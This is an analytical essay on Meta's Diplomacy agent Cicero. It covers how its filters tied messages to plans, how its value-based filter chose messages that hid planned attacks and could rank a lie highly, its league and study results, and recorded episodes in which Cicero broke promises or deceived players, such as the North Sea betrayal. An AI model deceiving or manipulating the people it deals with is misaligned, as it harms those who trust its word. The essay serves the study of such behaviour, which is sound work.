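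Control over Cicero's messages was probably weakest when it wrote to a player it planned to attack. People rarely announce an attack to the victim, so few messages in the training data were labeled with a planned attack on the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those the model had trained on. A language model is least predictable in such cases because it has few examples to imitate.

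Cicero could not reliably avoid the problem by staying silent, either. The model that decided when to write did not take Cicero's plan into account. In the first two years of each game, the team also had Cicero try to send every player at least one message per turn, including anyone it was about to attack.

### The filters

Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* describes the final step as filtering messages to "ensure consistency with our intents," among other aims. The correspondence filter, which was responsible for this consistency, was less reliable than this description suggests.

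Cicero filtered its candidate messages using a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. The filter calculated the probability of Cicero's planned orders before and after adding a message to the conversation. If the message noticeably lowered that probability, Cicero discarded it. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Burgundy, "I'll stay out of Burgundy" should lower the probability of that move.

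To set the cutoff, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent had played against people. Annotators had found 20 messages that contradicted the intent. At the chosen cutoff of −0.005, the filter caught 65% of them, or 13, and also discarded 24% of the other messages, about 18 false alarms for every contradiction it caught. With only 20 examples, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%. The team also chose the cutoff on the same messages it used to measure performance, which tends to make a filter look more accurate than it is.

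The filter may also have been unable to reject a message when the planned orders already had a probability below 0.005. Its description suggests that it measured a plain difference in probability, and a probability that low could not fall far enough to trigger a rejection. This would happen most easily with an attack that hardly anyone would expect after the conversation, such as one on a trusted ally.

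These figures allow a rough estimate of how many contradictions got past the filter. About 2% of messages contradicted the intent in the early games, and about 7% did in the experts' 126 situations. If the filter performed as measured on both, between 0.9% and 3.4% of the messages that passed it would be contradictions, or roughly 50 to 180 of the 5,277 that Cicero sent in its league games. The estimate could be well off, because the other filters would have caught some of these and neither sample represents the final system in ordinary play. It is consistent with Bakhtin and colleagues' statement that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans," and with "largely honest," but not with Lewis's claim about all messages.

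A Diplomacy expert also reviewed the correspondence filter in five games that Cicero played against itself. Most of the messages it removed were not clearly inconsistent with the plan, but the expert thought the conversation was better without them because they were either bad or "generic waffle." The expert found no case in these games where the filter had blocked an inconsistent message that would have helped Cicero.

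The team trained a larger set of filters, 16 classifiers in all, to catch nonsense by distinguishing real human messages from damaged or machine-written ones. To create the damaged examples, they swapped place names, so that "Move to Paris" might become "Move to Picardy," or masked half of a message and had a weaker model fill in the gaps. They made other examples to train the classifiers to catch mistakes in counting, negation and explanations. If any classifier rated a message as likely enough to be nonsense, Cicero discarded it.

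The nonsense classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they checked in the league games. They caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 expert-labeled messages. Twelve of the classifiers also took the intent as input, so they may have caught some contradictions that the correspondence filter missed.

But the classifiers could not recognize lies as such. They learned to accept messages that people had written, and some of those were lies, so a fluent, plausible falsehood about a third player would look like a normal human message. The classifiers also missed some plain contradictions. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, to move to Venice and then objected to the move.

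To filter out messages about personal matters, the team used a list of about 100 blocked words and phrases. Human players often chat about their lives, earlier games or problems with the website, and the language model had learned to imitate this even though it had no life or earlier games to describe. The developers went through messages from self-play games, collected expressions typical of such chat, such as "timezone," "previous game" and "internet," and rejected any message that contained one. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the list blocked ten. It could stop only the phrases the developers had thought to include, and it missed the message about a girlfriend on the phone that Park and colleagues cite.

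### What the control did not cover

Some of these gaps were deliberate. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also specify third parties' actions or the tone of a message, but decided against them because richer intents are harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to produce combinations absent from the language model's training data.

The language model received only part of what the planner had worked out. The planner predicted what all six opponents would do, but the intent for a message to Austria included only Cicero's and Austria's orders. If Cicero told Austria that Italy was about to attack, no filter checked that claim against the planner's prediction for Italy. The reasons Cicero gave were even less constrained. The planner chose moves by comparing numbers and produced no explanation in words, so when Cicero wrote "because,"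 the language model supplied a reason that a person might have given. The classifier for explanations could only judge whether that reason resembled a human one.

Cicero's expressions of goodwill were also imitation, and the team encouraged them. To improve Cicero's first message of a game, the team inserted two sample messages by Diplomacy experts into its conversation history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In one published sample, Austria tells Germany, "I always like to see Germany doing well." Cicero's opening messages copied this friendly style whatever moves it planned.

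The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that the link between messages and plans was so short-lived that it "hardly deserved the name" of consistency, and that Cicero gamed a badly written rule. The first criticism is largely fair, since the control applied only when Cicero wrote a message. The second implies that some part of Cicero searched for ways around the rule. Nothing in the training of its language model did this, although the value-based filter did select among messages during play by removing those that seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.

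| What a message was about | Where the content came from | Bound to Cicero's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's own orders this turn | The planner; the correspondence filter then checked the message | Yes, when Cicero wrote the message, with some errors |
| The recipient's orders this turn | Plausible orders that scored best for Cicero | Only as a proposal |
| Either player's orders in later turns | An imitation model's guess, up to the next movement turn | No |
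| What other players would do or had said | The language model, which could see Cicero's other conversations | No |
| Reasons for a move | The language model; one classifier checked whether they sounded human | No |
| Trust, friendship and other feelings | The language model, and expert samples for the first message | No |
| Biography and life outside the game | The language model, minus about 100 blocked phrases | No |

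## How Cicero selected messages for their effect on the listener

Cicero's developers wanted its messages to match its plans, but they also wanted other players to respond in ways that helped Cicero. In their supplementary materials, Bakhtin and colleagues state that the value-based filter picks messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent." The effect on the listener also helped determine what Cicero proposed and, to a lesser extent, whom it wrote to.

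### Proposing the move worth most to Cicero

For each message, Cicero proposed the recipient's move that would score best for Cicero if Cicero played its own planned orders. The move had to be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move in each of two predictions, the planner's prediction of what the recipient would do and a prediction of what a person would bring up at that point in the conversation. If no move met both thresholds, Cicero used the orders a person would most likely bring up.

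Suppose that Cicero is playing Italy and writing to Austria, with these invented numbers:

| Austria's move | Planner's prediction | Chance that a person would bring it up | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Russia in Galicia | 50% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Hold all units | 25% | 20% | 0.15 |
| Support Cicero's fleet into Greece | 15% | 30% | 0.19 |
| Leave Trieste empty for Cicero | 1% | 2% | 0.24 |

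The cutoffs are 5% and 4%. Moving into Trieste unopposed would be best for Cicero, but that move fails both tests, so Cicero asks Austria for support into Greece. Austria probably wasn't going to give that support, but it might agree.

The first test favored moves that were good for the recipient, because the most calculating of piKL's six player types nearly always plays its highest-scoring move. If one of Austria's moves is clearly its best, that type alone gives the move about a sixth of the total probability. No other move can have more than about five sixths, so Austria's best move is at least about a fifth as likely as any other, which is above the cutoff of one tenth.

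However, a move that was bad for the recipient could also pass. Suppose that after a friendly conversation, people in Austria's position would do Cicero a favor half the time, even though it lowers their expected score by 0.03. Averaged over the six types, piKL would give the favor a probability of about 20% and the alternative about 80%. The favor has a quarter of the top probability, well above the cutoff. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero makes plans for other players "that could benefit them." That is accurate, but the recipient's benefit only affected which moves made the shortlist, and Cicero chose among those based on its own score.

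In a test game described in the *Science* paper, Cicero made a proposal that appealed to both sides. Cicero, playing France, and one of the paper's authors, playing Turkey, both wanted Tunis, and Turkey refused to give it up. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called them impossible targets, Cicero listed the fleet moves that would make the plan work, and Turkey replied, "good ideas." In the Stanford lecture *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, pointed out that the plan also left Tunis to France, because Turkey's units would be busy elsewhere.

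### Filtering out messages that would hurt Cicero

The language model was given all of Cicero's orders for the turn, including any planned attack on the person it was writing to. In preliminary testing, Cicero, playing England, told France of its hostile intentions, said that France "must be wiped from the board," and finished with "Please provide a croissant." Brown told the Stanford audience that messages like this motivated the value-based filter. In such cases, he said, the team wanted Cicero to send nothing or something "much more bland," and not necessarily "an outright lie."

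The filter worked in four steps:

1. Cicero drew eight candidate messages from the language model.
2. For each candidate, the imitation model predicted how a person would act after reading it, and piKL adjusted that prediction for the recipient's own interests.
3. Cicero calculated its expected score if it played its planned orders against the predicted response.
4. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero dropped the bottom three and sent one of the other five at random.

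Step 3 can be written as a formula, where *m* is the message, *a* is Cicero's planned action and *b* is a possible action by the recipient:

V(m) = Σ_b π(b | m) · u(a, b)

The average score in a seven-player game is about 0.143, so a gap of 0.007 is roughly 5% of an average result. The factor of 1.1 matters only when the worst candidate scores below 0.07, which means Cicero is already doing badly. The team chose these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time and ignore small differences that might be noise.

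Bakhtin and colleagues considered always sending the top-scoring message but decided against it, because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Meta therefore overstates this step when it describes it as filtering messages to "maximize value."

### An example with three messages

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to move an army from Burgundy into Munich, an empty German supply center. Germany has an army in Kiel, which could move to Munich and block the attack or go to Holland. Cicero's expected score is 0.20 if it gets into Munich and 0.15 if Germany blocks it. These numbers are again invented. To keep the example small, the filter drops only the worst of three messages.

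| Message to Germany | Chance that Germany blocks | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking Munich this turn." | 90% | 0.155 |
| "What are your plans this turn?" | 30% | 0.185 |
| "England looks dangerous. Can you move Kiel to Holland?" | 15% | 0.1925 |

The gap between the best and worst messages is 0.0375, more than five times the threshold, so Cicero drops the first message and sends one of the other two. Neither need contain a false statement, but dropping the first message keeps Germany from learning about the attack.

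If the language model had written only the second and third messages, their scores would still differ by enough (0.0075) to trigger the filter, but this time it would drop the neutral question. The remaining message draws attention to England while Cicero attacks from the west. The rule for proposals would have a similar effect, because if Cicero plans to enter Munich, the German move worth most to Cicero is probably one that leaves Munich open.

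An outright lie could rank above all three messages. If "I'll stay out of Munich" lowered the chance of a block to 10%, it would score 0.195. The value-based filter did not check whether a message was true, so only the other filters could stop the lie, mainly the correspondence filter, which had missed about a third of contradictions in testing.

The filter had only a limited ability to favor such messages, though. It chose among messages that the language model had already written from Cicero's real plan, and it never requested new ones. Each of the eight candidates had a one in eight chance of being sent before filtering, and each of the five survivors had a one in five chance afterward. The filter could therefore make a misleading message at most 1.6 times as likely, and only in the roughly 15% of cases where it acted. If five of the eight candidates revealed the attack, two of them would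 survive, and Cicero would still have a 40% chance of sending one.

The same calculation usually favors candor between allies. If Cicero plans to support a German attack, a clear message makes Germany more likely to carry it out, so the clear message scores higher than a vague one. The filter favors discretion when openness wouldn't help Cicero.

### Withholding as a principle

Bakhtin and colleagues defend this discretion by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plans to play rock should not say so, because an opponent who believes it will play paper and win. Cicero likewise had to coordinate with its allies without revealing plans that an enemy could use.

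*We need to talk about Cicero* cites this comparison as evidence that the developers understood the trade-off between honesty and exploitability but believed they could build a player that was both successful and fully honest. The trade-off is real, but "fully honest" overstates the claim in Meta's paper, which says "largely honest." The comparison also justifies only keeping quiet. A player can decline to announce rock without claiming to play paper, although the filter would have scored the false claim just as favorably if the opponent was likely to believe it.

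Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, questioned whether the secrecy was necessary. He told Vice that Cicero performed better "even if CICERO just straight out said it was attacking." He admits to attacks in his own games because doing so makes his promises of peace more believable. He also said Cicero had learned on its own not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly.

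Goff gave no figures, and no published test removed only the value-based filter, so it is hard to tell whether he was right about performance. His remark that Cicero learned discretion on its own is only partly true. Cicero could pick up reticence from the human messages it imitated, but its training never rewarded it for keeping quiet, and the team also built a filter to keep it from revealing too much.

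The developers tested whether the filter improved Cicero's messages by having Diplomacy experts compare messages it had kept with messages it had dropped, in 127 situations where it would have acted. When the experts preferred one of the two, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, a statistically significant result. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, or more if some comparisons ended in ties, so the real advantage over chance could be small. The test did not measure whether real opponents responded as the filter predicted.

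### Why messages could work only through beliefs

A simpler design would have trained one model to predict Cicero's final score directly from the text of a message. But friendly messages often go with good results because people write them to their allies, so such a model could easily predict a higher score for a friendly message even if the wording did nothing to help Cicero win.

To reduce this problem, Bakhtin and colleagues assumed that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs." Under this assumption, a message could change Cicero's expected score only by changing the orders Cicero expected the recipient to play. The message first changed the imitation model's prediction, and piKL then reduced the probability of responses that would hurt the recipient. An offer that was too good to be true, or a request for an obviously bad move, would therefore gain little, even if people in the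 training games had often gone along with similar messages.

The developers also assumed, realistically, that the recipient would not know Cicero's exact orders, since orders in Diplomacy are secret. When they scored a message, they let the predicted response adapt to Cicero's planned attack only as far as the message revealed it. This is why a message that revealed the attack scored so badly.

The developers claimed only that this partly solved the problem of cause and effect, because the filter used the imitation model to predict how other people would react. That model could still make the mistake it had made with Russia's false thank-you note about Belgium. If Cicero's language model wrote "Thanks for agreeing to leave Munich open," the imitation model might wrongly predict that Germany would now leave it open. piKL would correct some of this error, but the message could still score too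 high.

### When to write, and to whom

Before writing a message, Cicero used a separate model, the message scheduler, to decide whether to contact a player. The scheduler was trained on human games to predict how long a player would wait before writing to each of the others, or whether they would write again that turn. During play, Cicero ran it separately for each of the six opponents.

The webDiplomacy archive did not record when turns began or ended, and the scheduler often planned messages for just before the deadline or after it. The team therefore used only the scheduler's prediction of whether to write. If it predicted a message, Cicero waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to plan and write the message.

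Imitating the average player would also have made Cicero too quiet. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, and Bakhtin and colleagues believed that less experienced players missed many chances to coordinate. They already had Cicero try to contact every player each turn during the first two years. They added a second rule for the whole game, under which Cicero contacted a player whenever its initial plan had either of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent.

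After the first two years, this second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, though it accounted for less than about 16% of Cicero's messages in that period. It gave Cicero an extra reason to write to people it planned to cooperate with, but there was no such rule for people it planned to attack. The scheduler had no access to Cicero's plans, but it had access to Cicero's conversations, so it might have learned that people who have just arranged an attack often stop writing to the victim.

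A player who wrote to Cicero would usually get a reply. Cicero ignored a message only if the scheduler estimated at least a 75% probability that there would be no further message. This rule matched human judgments in 92% of 59 test cases, although the team had used the same cases to choose the threshold. Cicero also couldn't easily stay vague by sending short messages. It discarded any of its own messages under 20 characters if it was the first to that player that turn or followed another short one, because short, dull messages tended to lead to more of them.

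As the developers describe it, the value-based filter compared the eight candidate messages only with one another, so it could not choose to send nothing either. To withhold a plan from someone it was talking to, Cicero usually had to write about something else.

### No estimate of lost trust

Cicero considered only the current turn when making all these choices. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it could not predict how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game. In the Munich example, Germany might remember the request to move to Holland and refuse to work with Cicero for the next five years. The score of 0.1925 does not account for that possibility, nor does it credit the honest warning, which Goff thought would make Cicero's later promises more believable.

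Brown said in his Stanford lecture that the team always based Cicero's messages on its real plans because of this limitation. The best human players lie occasionally, he said, when the gain on the board outweighs the damage to the relationship. Cicero could not make that comparison because its value function did not take the conversation as input. Changing this would have required far more data and computation. The developers wrote that modeling long-term relationships might let Cicero use dialogue "more strategically," which could have meant more of the candor Goff recommended or better-timed lies.

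## How well Cicero played and how much its talk contributed

Cicero could not account for how a lie might hurt it in the long term, but it outscored most of the people it played. Its league score reflects both its moves and its messages, and Meta never tested a silent version against people. Other evidence suggests most of Cicero's advantage came from its moves.

### The league results

Cicero played its 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in a blitz league on webDiplomacy.net, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play. It averaged 25.8% of the score, and the six other players in each game split the rest, averaging 12.4% each. An equal share would have been 14.3%.

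Bakhtin and colleagues list every participant's average score, and Cicero's ranked 10th of 83. But six of the nine people above it had played only one game, in which luck matters a lot. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, so Meta could say it ranked in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second.

| Participants with five or more games | Games | Average score |
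|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 11 | 35.1% |
| Cicero | 40 | 25.8% |
| Next person | 6 | 24.5% |
| All 18 people together | 129 | 14.4% |

The developers gave no margin of error for these scores. In their simulated games, a score of about 32% had a margin of 1.7 percentage points after 280 games. If league scores varied as much, the margin would be about 4.5 points for Cicero's 40 games and almost nine for the leader's 11. Cicero was clearly better than the average league player, but the results are too uncertain to tell whether the leader was better than Cicero.

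Cicero also won an eight-game tournament against 20 people within the league. Participants could play up to six games and only their best three counted, so playing often was an advantage. Only six of the 21 participants played five or more.

The format probably helped Cicero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that a machine can send detailed answers to all six opponents throughout a game, which no human can do. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that slower games, where people negotiate in more detail, would be a harder test. Ending the games in 1908 also limited how long anyone could hold a grudge, and hidden usernames kept opponents from learning Cicero's habits from one game to the next.

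The time pressure may also have helped Cicero pass as human. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they thought Cicero was a machine, although one person said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of its accounts. The developers suspect that players overlooked its mistakes because they were rushed and because people sometimes make similar ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz called Cicero "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" after looking at one sample game between a person and six bots. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment on Mowshowitz's blog that expert players generally considered its strategy and tactics extremely strong but saw room for improvement in its dialogue.

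### Coordinating with other players

One way to measure the value of talk is to count how often players coordinate their orders. Bakhtin and colleagues call a support move coordinated if the other player makes the supported move.

To see how much conversation helped, researchers compared the orders Cicero played in the league with the orders its planner had chosen at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent, would have done in the same positions. The figures are averages per game.

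| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports given or received that changed the outcome | Coordinated support moves, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, as played | 6.875 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| Cicero, before any talk that turn | 5.775 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 0.975 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 3.514 |

Conversation gave Cicero about one extra coordinated support every two games, an increase of 25%. People still had 35% more coordinated supports than Cicero. They offered other players about as many supports as Cicero did, but their supports more often matched what the other player was doing.

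This comparison probably understates the value of Cicero's messages, because the developers replaced only Cicero's orders and kept those the other players had submitted after the conversations. If Cicero persuaded Austria to support a move Cicero had planned from the start, that support would count in both of Cicero's rows. The planner could also draw on conversations from earlier turns. Even so, Cicero's coordination as played was well below the human level.

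### Simulated games and the value of talking more

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran simulated games in which they could switch off parts of Cicero. Each test put one agent against six copies of another and had it play each of the seven powers 40 times, for 280 games. In most tests the six opponents were imitation agents, which copied human moves and messages without planning. Fewer tests used six copies of Cicero, which took much more computation.

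| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, more talkative | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
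| Imitation agent, more talkative | 23.6% | 4.8% |

The margins of error are between 0.5 and 1.9 points, except for the two scores of 14.3%, which have none because all seven agents are identical and certain to average an equal share.

At first sight, Cicero's talk looks extremely valuable in the left-hand column. Its score fell by more than half when it was silent, and the talkative version, which sent about four times as many messages, won half of all the points.

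But the developers warned against this reading. Scores against imitation agents correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages, and their content had no visible effect. The imitation agents had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages go with friendly behavior, so they became friendlier toward anyone who wrote a lot. This is the same mistake about cause and effect as with the false thank-you note about Belgium.

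Writing more had much less influence on copies of Cicero. Against them, the talkative version gained only 1.4 points, which is close to the margin of error. Planning mattered against both kinds of opponent. Cicero scored about six points lower against each when the developers replaced the value function from self-play with one trained only on human games. Conversation still had some value against copies of Cicero, since an agent that neither wrote nor read messages scored 10.5%, nearly four points below an equal share.

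These tests also provide little evidence about whether honesty helped Cicero. Removing the intents, which tied its messages to its plans, raised its score slightly against imitation agents and made no measurable difference against other Ciceros. However, the developers also switched off all the filters in this version, which let it send more messages, and that alone could explain the gain against imitation agents.

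In the league, Cicero used the talkative settings, so its human opponents played the version that had exploited the imitation agents. Nobody knows how strongly the same effect works on people. Mowshowitz advises players to expect an attack when someone suddenly stops writing or starts sending much shorter messages, which suggests that people also treat frequent messages as a sign of goodwill. But Cicero sent fewer messages than it received, about 132 per game compared with about 160.

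### Testing persuasion with the plans recorded first

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested Cicero's communication separately from its game results in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games with 168 seats in total. People took 69 of the seats, with two to four people in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league, and most games ended after 14 movement turns.

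They also told the players in advance that they would face a machine and asked them to guess which powers it controlled. Players marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. In total, people and Ciceros sent 27,665 messages.

To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players would have done without the conversation. They therefore asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiation began. For Cicero, they recorded the intents from its planner. They then used software to translate messages into a formal notation, from which they could extract the moves that players promised or suggested. This gave them two tests:

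persuasion: the suggested move is in the recipient's final orders but was not in their initial plan

broken commitment: the promised move is not in the sender's final orders

For example, if Germany plans to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment, whether it lied when it agreed or changed its mind later.

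| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 63 of 5,151 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 53 of 6,960 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 77 of 13,319 (0.6%) |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. When the recipient was a person, human attempts succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. People persuaded other people roughly 17 times per 1,000 messages, compared with nine times for Cicero.

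Part of this gap may come from which moves Cicero suggested. It proposed only moves that its planner rated as reasonably likely, and recipients would already have planned to make some of them. If the researchers counted such suggestions as attempts, those suggestions could never count as successes.

Suspicion of machines may explain another part of this result. These players knew that machines were in the game and could refuse a sensible proposal because they thought it came from one. Players in the league had no such warning, so Cicero may have persuaded them more often. The study therefore shows only that Cicero was less persuasive than people when players were looking for a bot.

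### How often Cicero and people broke their word

Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that people are more deceptive than Cicero. Their figures show fewer broken commitments per message for Cicero, but Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat, and filler lowers the per-message rate without making a player more reliable. The rates per seat are nearly equal, with 130 flagged messages from the 99 Ciceros (1.3 each) and 98 from the 69 people (1.4 each).

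The detector was also often wrong. An expert checked 4,792 messages, agreed with 20 of the 39 it had flagged, and found another eight it had missed. The detector looked back only one message and could not detect false promises of an alliance, a common kind of human lie. It would also have missed false expressions of friendship from Cicero, and no control tied those expressions to Cicero's plans.

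The researchers' only data on deliberate lies were the labels that people gave their own messages. People marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to each other as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both numbers by all the messages that people sent and reported rates of 3.7% and 0.6%. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Dividing by the messages each group received gives 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people, so the rate for Cicero is still higher, but by a factor of less than three rather than about six.

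*Should I Trust You?* reports that players in the twelve human-only games described earlier marked 842 messages as lies, or 4.9% of the total. People in the 2024 study therefore lied to Cicero about as often as those players had lied to each other. They lied to each other unusually rarely, perhaps because they preferred to cooperate with the few other humans in the game. The researchers suggest instead that people felt free to lie to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

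Players suspected Cicero of lying far more often than it broke detectable promises. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies in messages between people, where they caught only five of the 45 lies and wrongly suspected 157 other messages. Their distrust would have made it harder for Cicero to negotiate, but it is weak evidence that Cicero lied.

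The labels also include human cases that fit the developers' defense of Cicero. In one, Germany asked a player who controlled France to keep Burgundy clear. The player agreed, marked the answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. The player may have promised sincerely and then changed their mind, which is how Goff described Cicero's accidental "lies." Cicero did not label its own messages, so the study could not separate such cases from deliberate lies in its play. The individual messages that critics have called lies need to be checked against what is known of Cicero's plans at the time.

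### Did players recognize the machine?

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people could reliably identify Cicero. They measured this with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a player's guesses that were right with the share of bots the player found. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end, and even people in their first game against Cicero reached 0.77.

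These scores don't show that people could reliably tell Cicero from a person, because about two thirds of each human player's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measured how well people found the bots, as the description suggests, a player who called every opponent a bot would have scored roughly 0.8. People did get better during the games, so they probably learned something from Cicero's play or messages.

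In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. The gap was much smaller for making plans, which 33% agreed they had been able to do with other players and 29% with the AIs.

### What "human-level" can mean

Meta claimed that Cicero achieved human-level performance in Diplomacy, a game that includes negotiation. Cicero's league results support this claim for anonymous blitz games. But human-level results don't show that it negotiated as well as people, because good moves can make up for weak messages.

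The 2024 games show how strong Cicero's moves were, though less clearly than its win count suggests. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues consider strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 59% of the seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The results by country are more informative. On average, Cicero finished with more supply centers than people did in all seven positions. Its lead was large as Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 to 1.1), but much smaller as France (7.7 to 6.7) and Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

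The same researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to see whether the content of its messages mattered. In each game, four copies played without messages. The other three could send normal messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the remaining 60. None of the differences from random messages was statistically significant. The best condition, messages about moves, added an estimated 0.2 supply centers, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

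Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for the University of Southern California, quotes Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, as calling Cicero's talk over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. This goes too far. Meta's experts found that 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages fit its plan, and the 2024 study itself flagged fewer than 1% of its messages as broken commitments. Random messages did no worse, but the only readers in those games were other Ciceros, which also gained little from extra talk in Meta's tests. People might well have stopped cooperating with a player who wrote nonsense.

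A later experiment tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by offering them to human players as advice. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, ran twelve games with 41 players. Each turn, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players did slightly better with only the moves than with no advice, slightly worse with only the messages, and best with both.

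Players rarely used the suggestions directly. Beginners accepted 33% of the suggested moves and 6% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6% and 3%. The experiment therefore measured the effect of seeing Cicero's advice more than the effect of sending its messages. Players benefited from seeing both moves and messages, which suggests that the messages helped them carry out the moves, even if they then used their own words. For example, one player changed the suggested message "bounce in Galicia again?" to "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?"

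This evidence supports the phrase "human-level negotiation" only in the sense that Cicero talked well enough to keep unsuspecting opponents cooperating in fast games. Its planner accounted for most of its advantage, and it did worse than people on measures of changing someone's mind and coordinating an attack. The league results also don't show whether Cicero would have kept its allies in longer games, where players have more time to compare its promises with its moves.

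A direct test of how much Cicero's talk contributed would have it play against people with its messages switched off or reduced to simple statements about moves. If it still won as often, its talk would have contributed little. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a future experiment of five to ten games with the reduced messages, but reported no results from it.

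## The recorded lies and broken promises, traced to their causes

A player can mean a promise and break it later, so comparing Cicero's messages with its moves isn't enough to tell whether it lied. Park and colleagues, whose critique appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2024, accept this distinction. They write that a player must make a commitment honestly and then uphold it, and they argue that Cicero failed on both counts.

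The critics' evidence consists of four episodes. Two come from game 438141, in which Cicero played France and dealt with England and Germany. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. In the last episode, Cicero claimed to be on the phone with a girlfriend. Cicero's design suggests how each could have happened, but these explanations are inferences, because the critics worked from transcripts, which show what Cicero wrote but not what it was planning.

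### What Meta released

Meta published records of Cicero's games alongside its code. The records include game data and visualizations, but only the conversations of players who agreed to their release, according to the code's README file, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The missing conversations matter because a message from Italy, for example, could have changed Cicero's plan toward England.

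Park and colleagues identify game 438141 by number, but their written account doesn't give the season or the orders that followed the messages, so readers can't tell from it whether Cicero's own units joined the attack it had discussed. The released game data should show whether they did, but may not show whether Cicero meant its promises, because the README doesn't mention any record of the plans that Cicero adopted and dropped during a turn.

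According to the README, Meta made Cicero's models available to people who request a password. A researcher could therefore load a game up to the moment of a disputed promise, run the planner a hundred times, and count how often it planned to break that promise. The result would be approximate because of the missing conversations, but better evidence than the transcript alone.

### The promise about the North Sea

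The North Sea borders London and Edinburgh, two of England's home supply centers. Park and colleagues report that in game 438141, Cicero and Germany decided to invade it. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It also said that "England thinks I'm supporting him."

A promise of support can decide a battle. If Germany attacks an English fleet in the North Sea with the support of one other unit, French support will save the fleet. If England counts on that support, it may send its other units elsewhere.

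Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero could not have simply changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England.

This does rule out the simplest version of the developers' defense, in which Cicero made a sincere promise and only later thought of attacking. But Cicero did not have to carry one plan from conversation to conversation, so the transcript leaves several possibilities:

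| Possible cause | Cicero's plan when it wrote to England | Did the message match a current plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner reversed itself twice | Support England | Yes |
| Separate machines had different plans | Support on one machine, attack on another | Yes, but only on England's machine |
| The promise was about a later turn | No real plan for that turn | There was nothing to match |
| The filters missed a contradiction | Attack England | No |

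A double reversal is possible because the planner worked from random samples, so two plans of nearly equal value could switch rank between runs even without a new message. England's request for help would also have made French support look more typical of a human player, but the planner gave typical human behavior so little weight that this could change the plan only if the two options were already close. A larger change would have required England's messages to alter the planner's forecast of England's moves.

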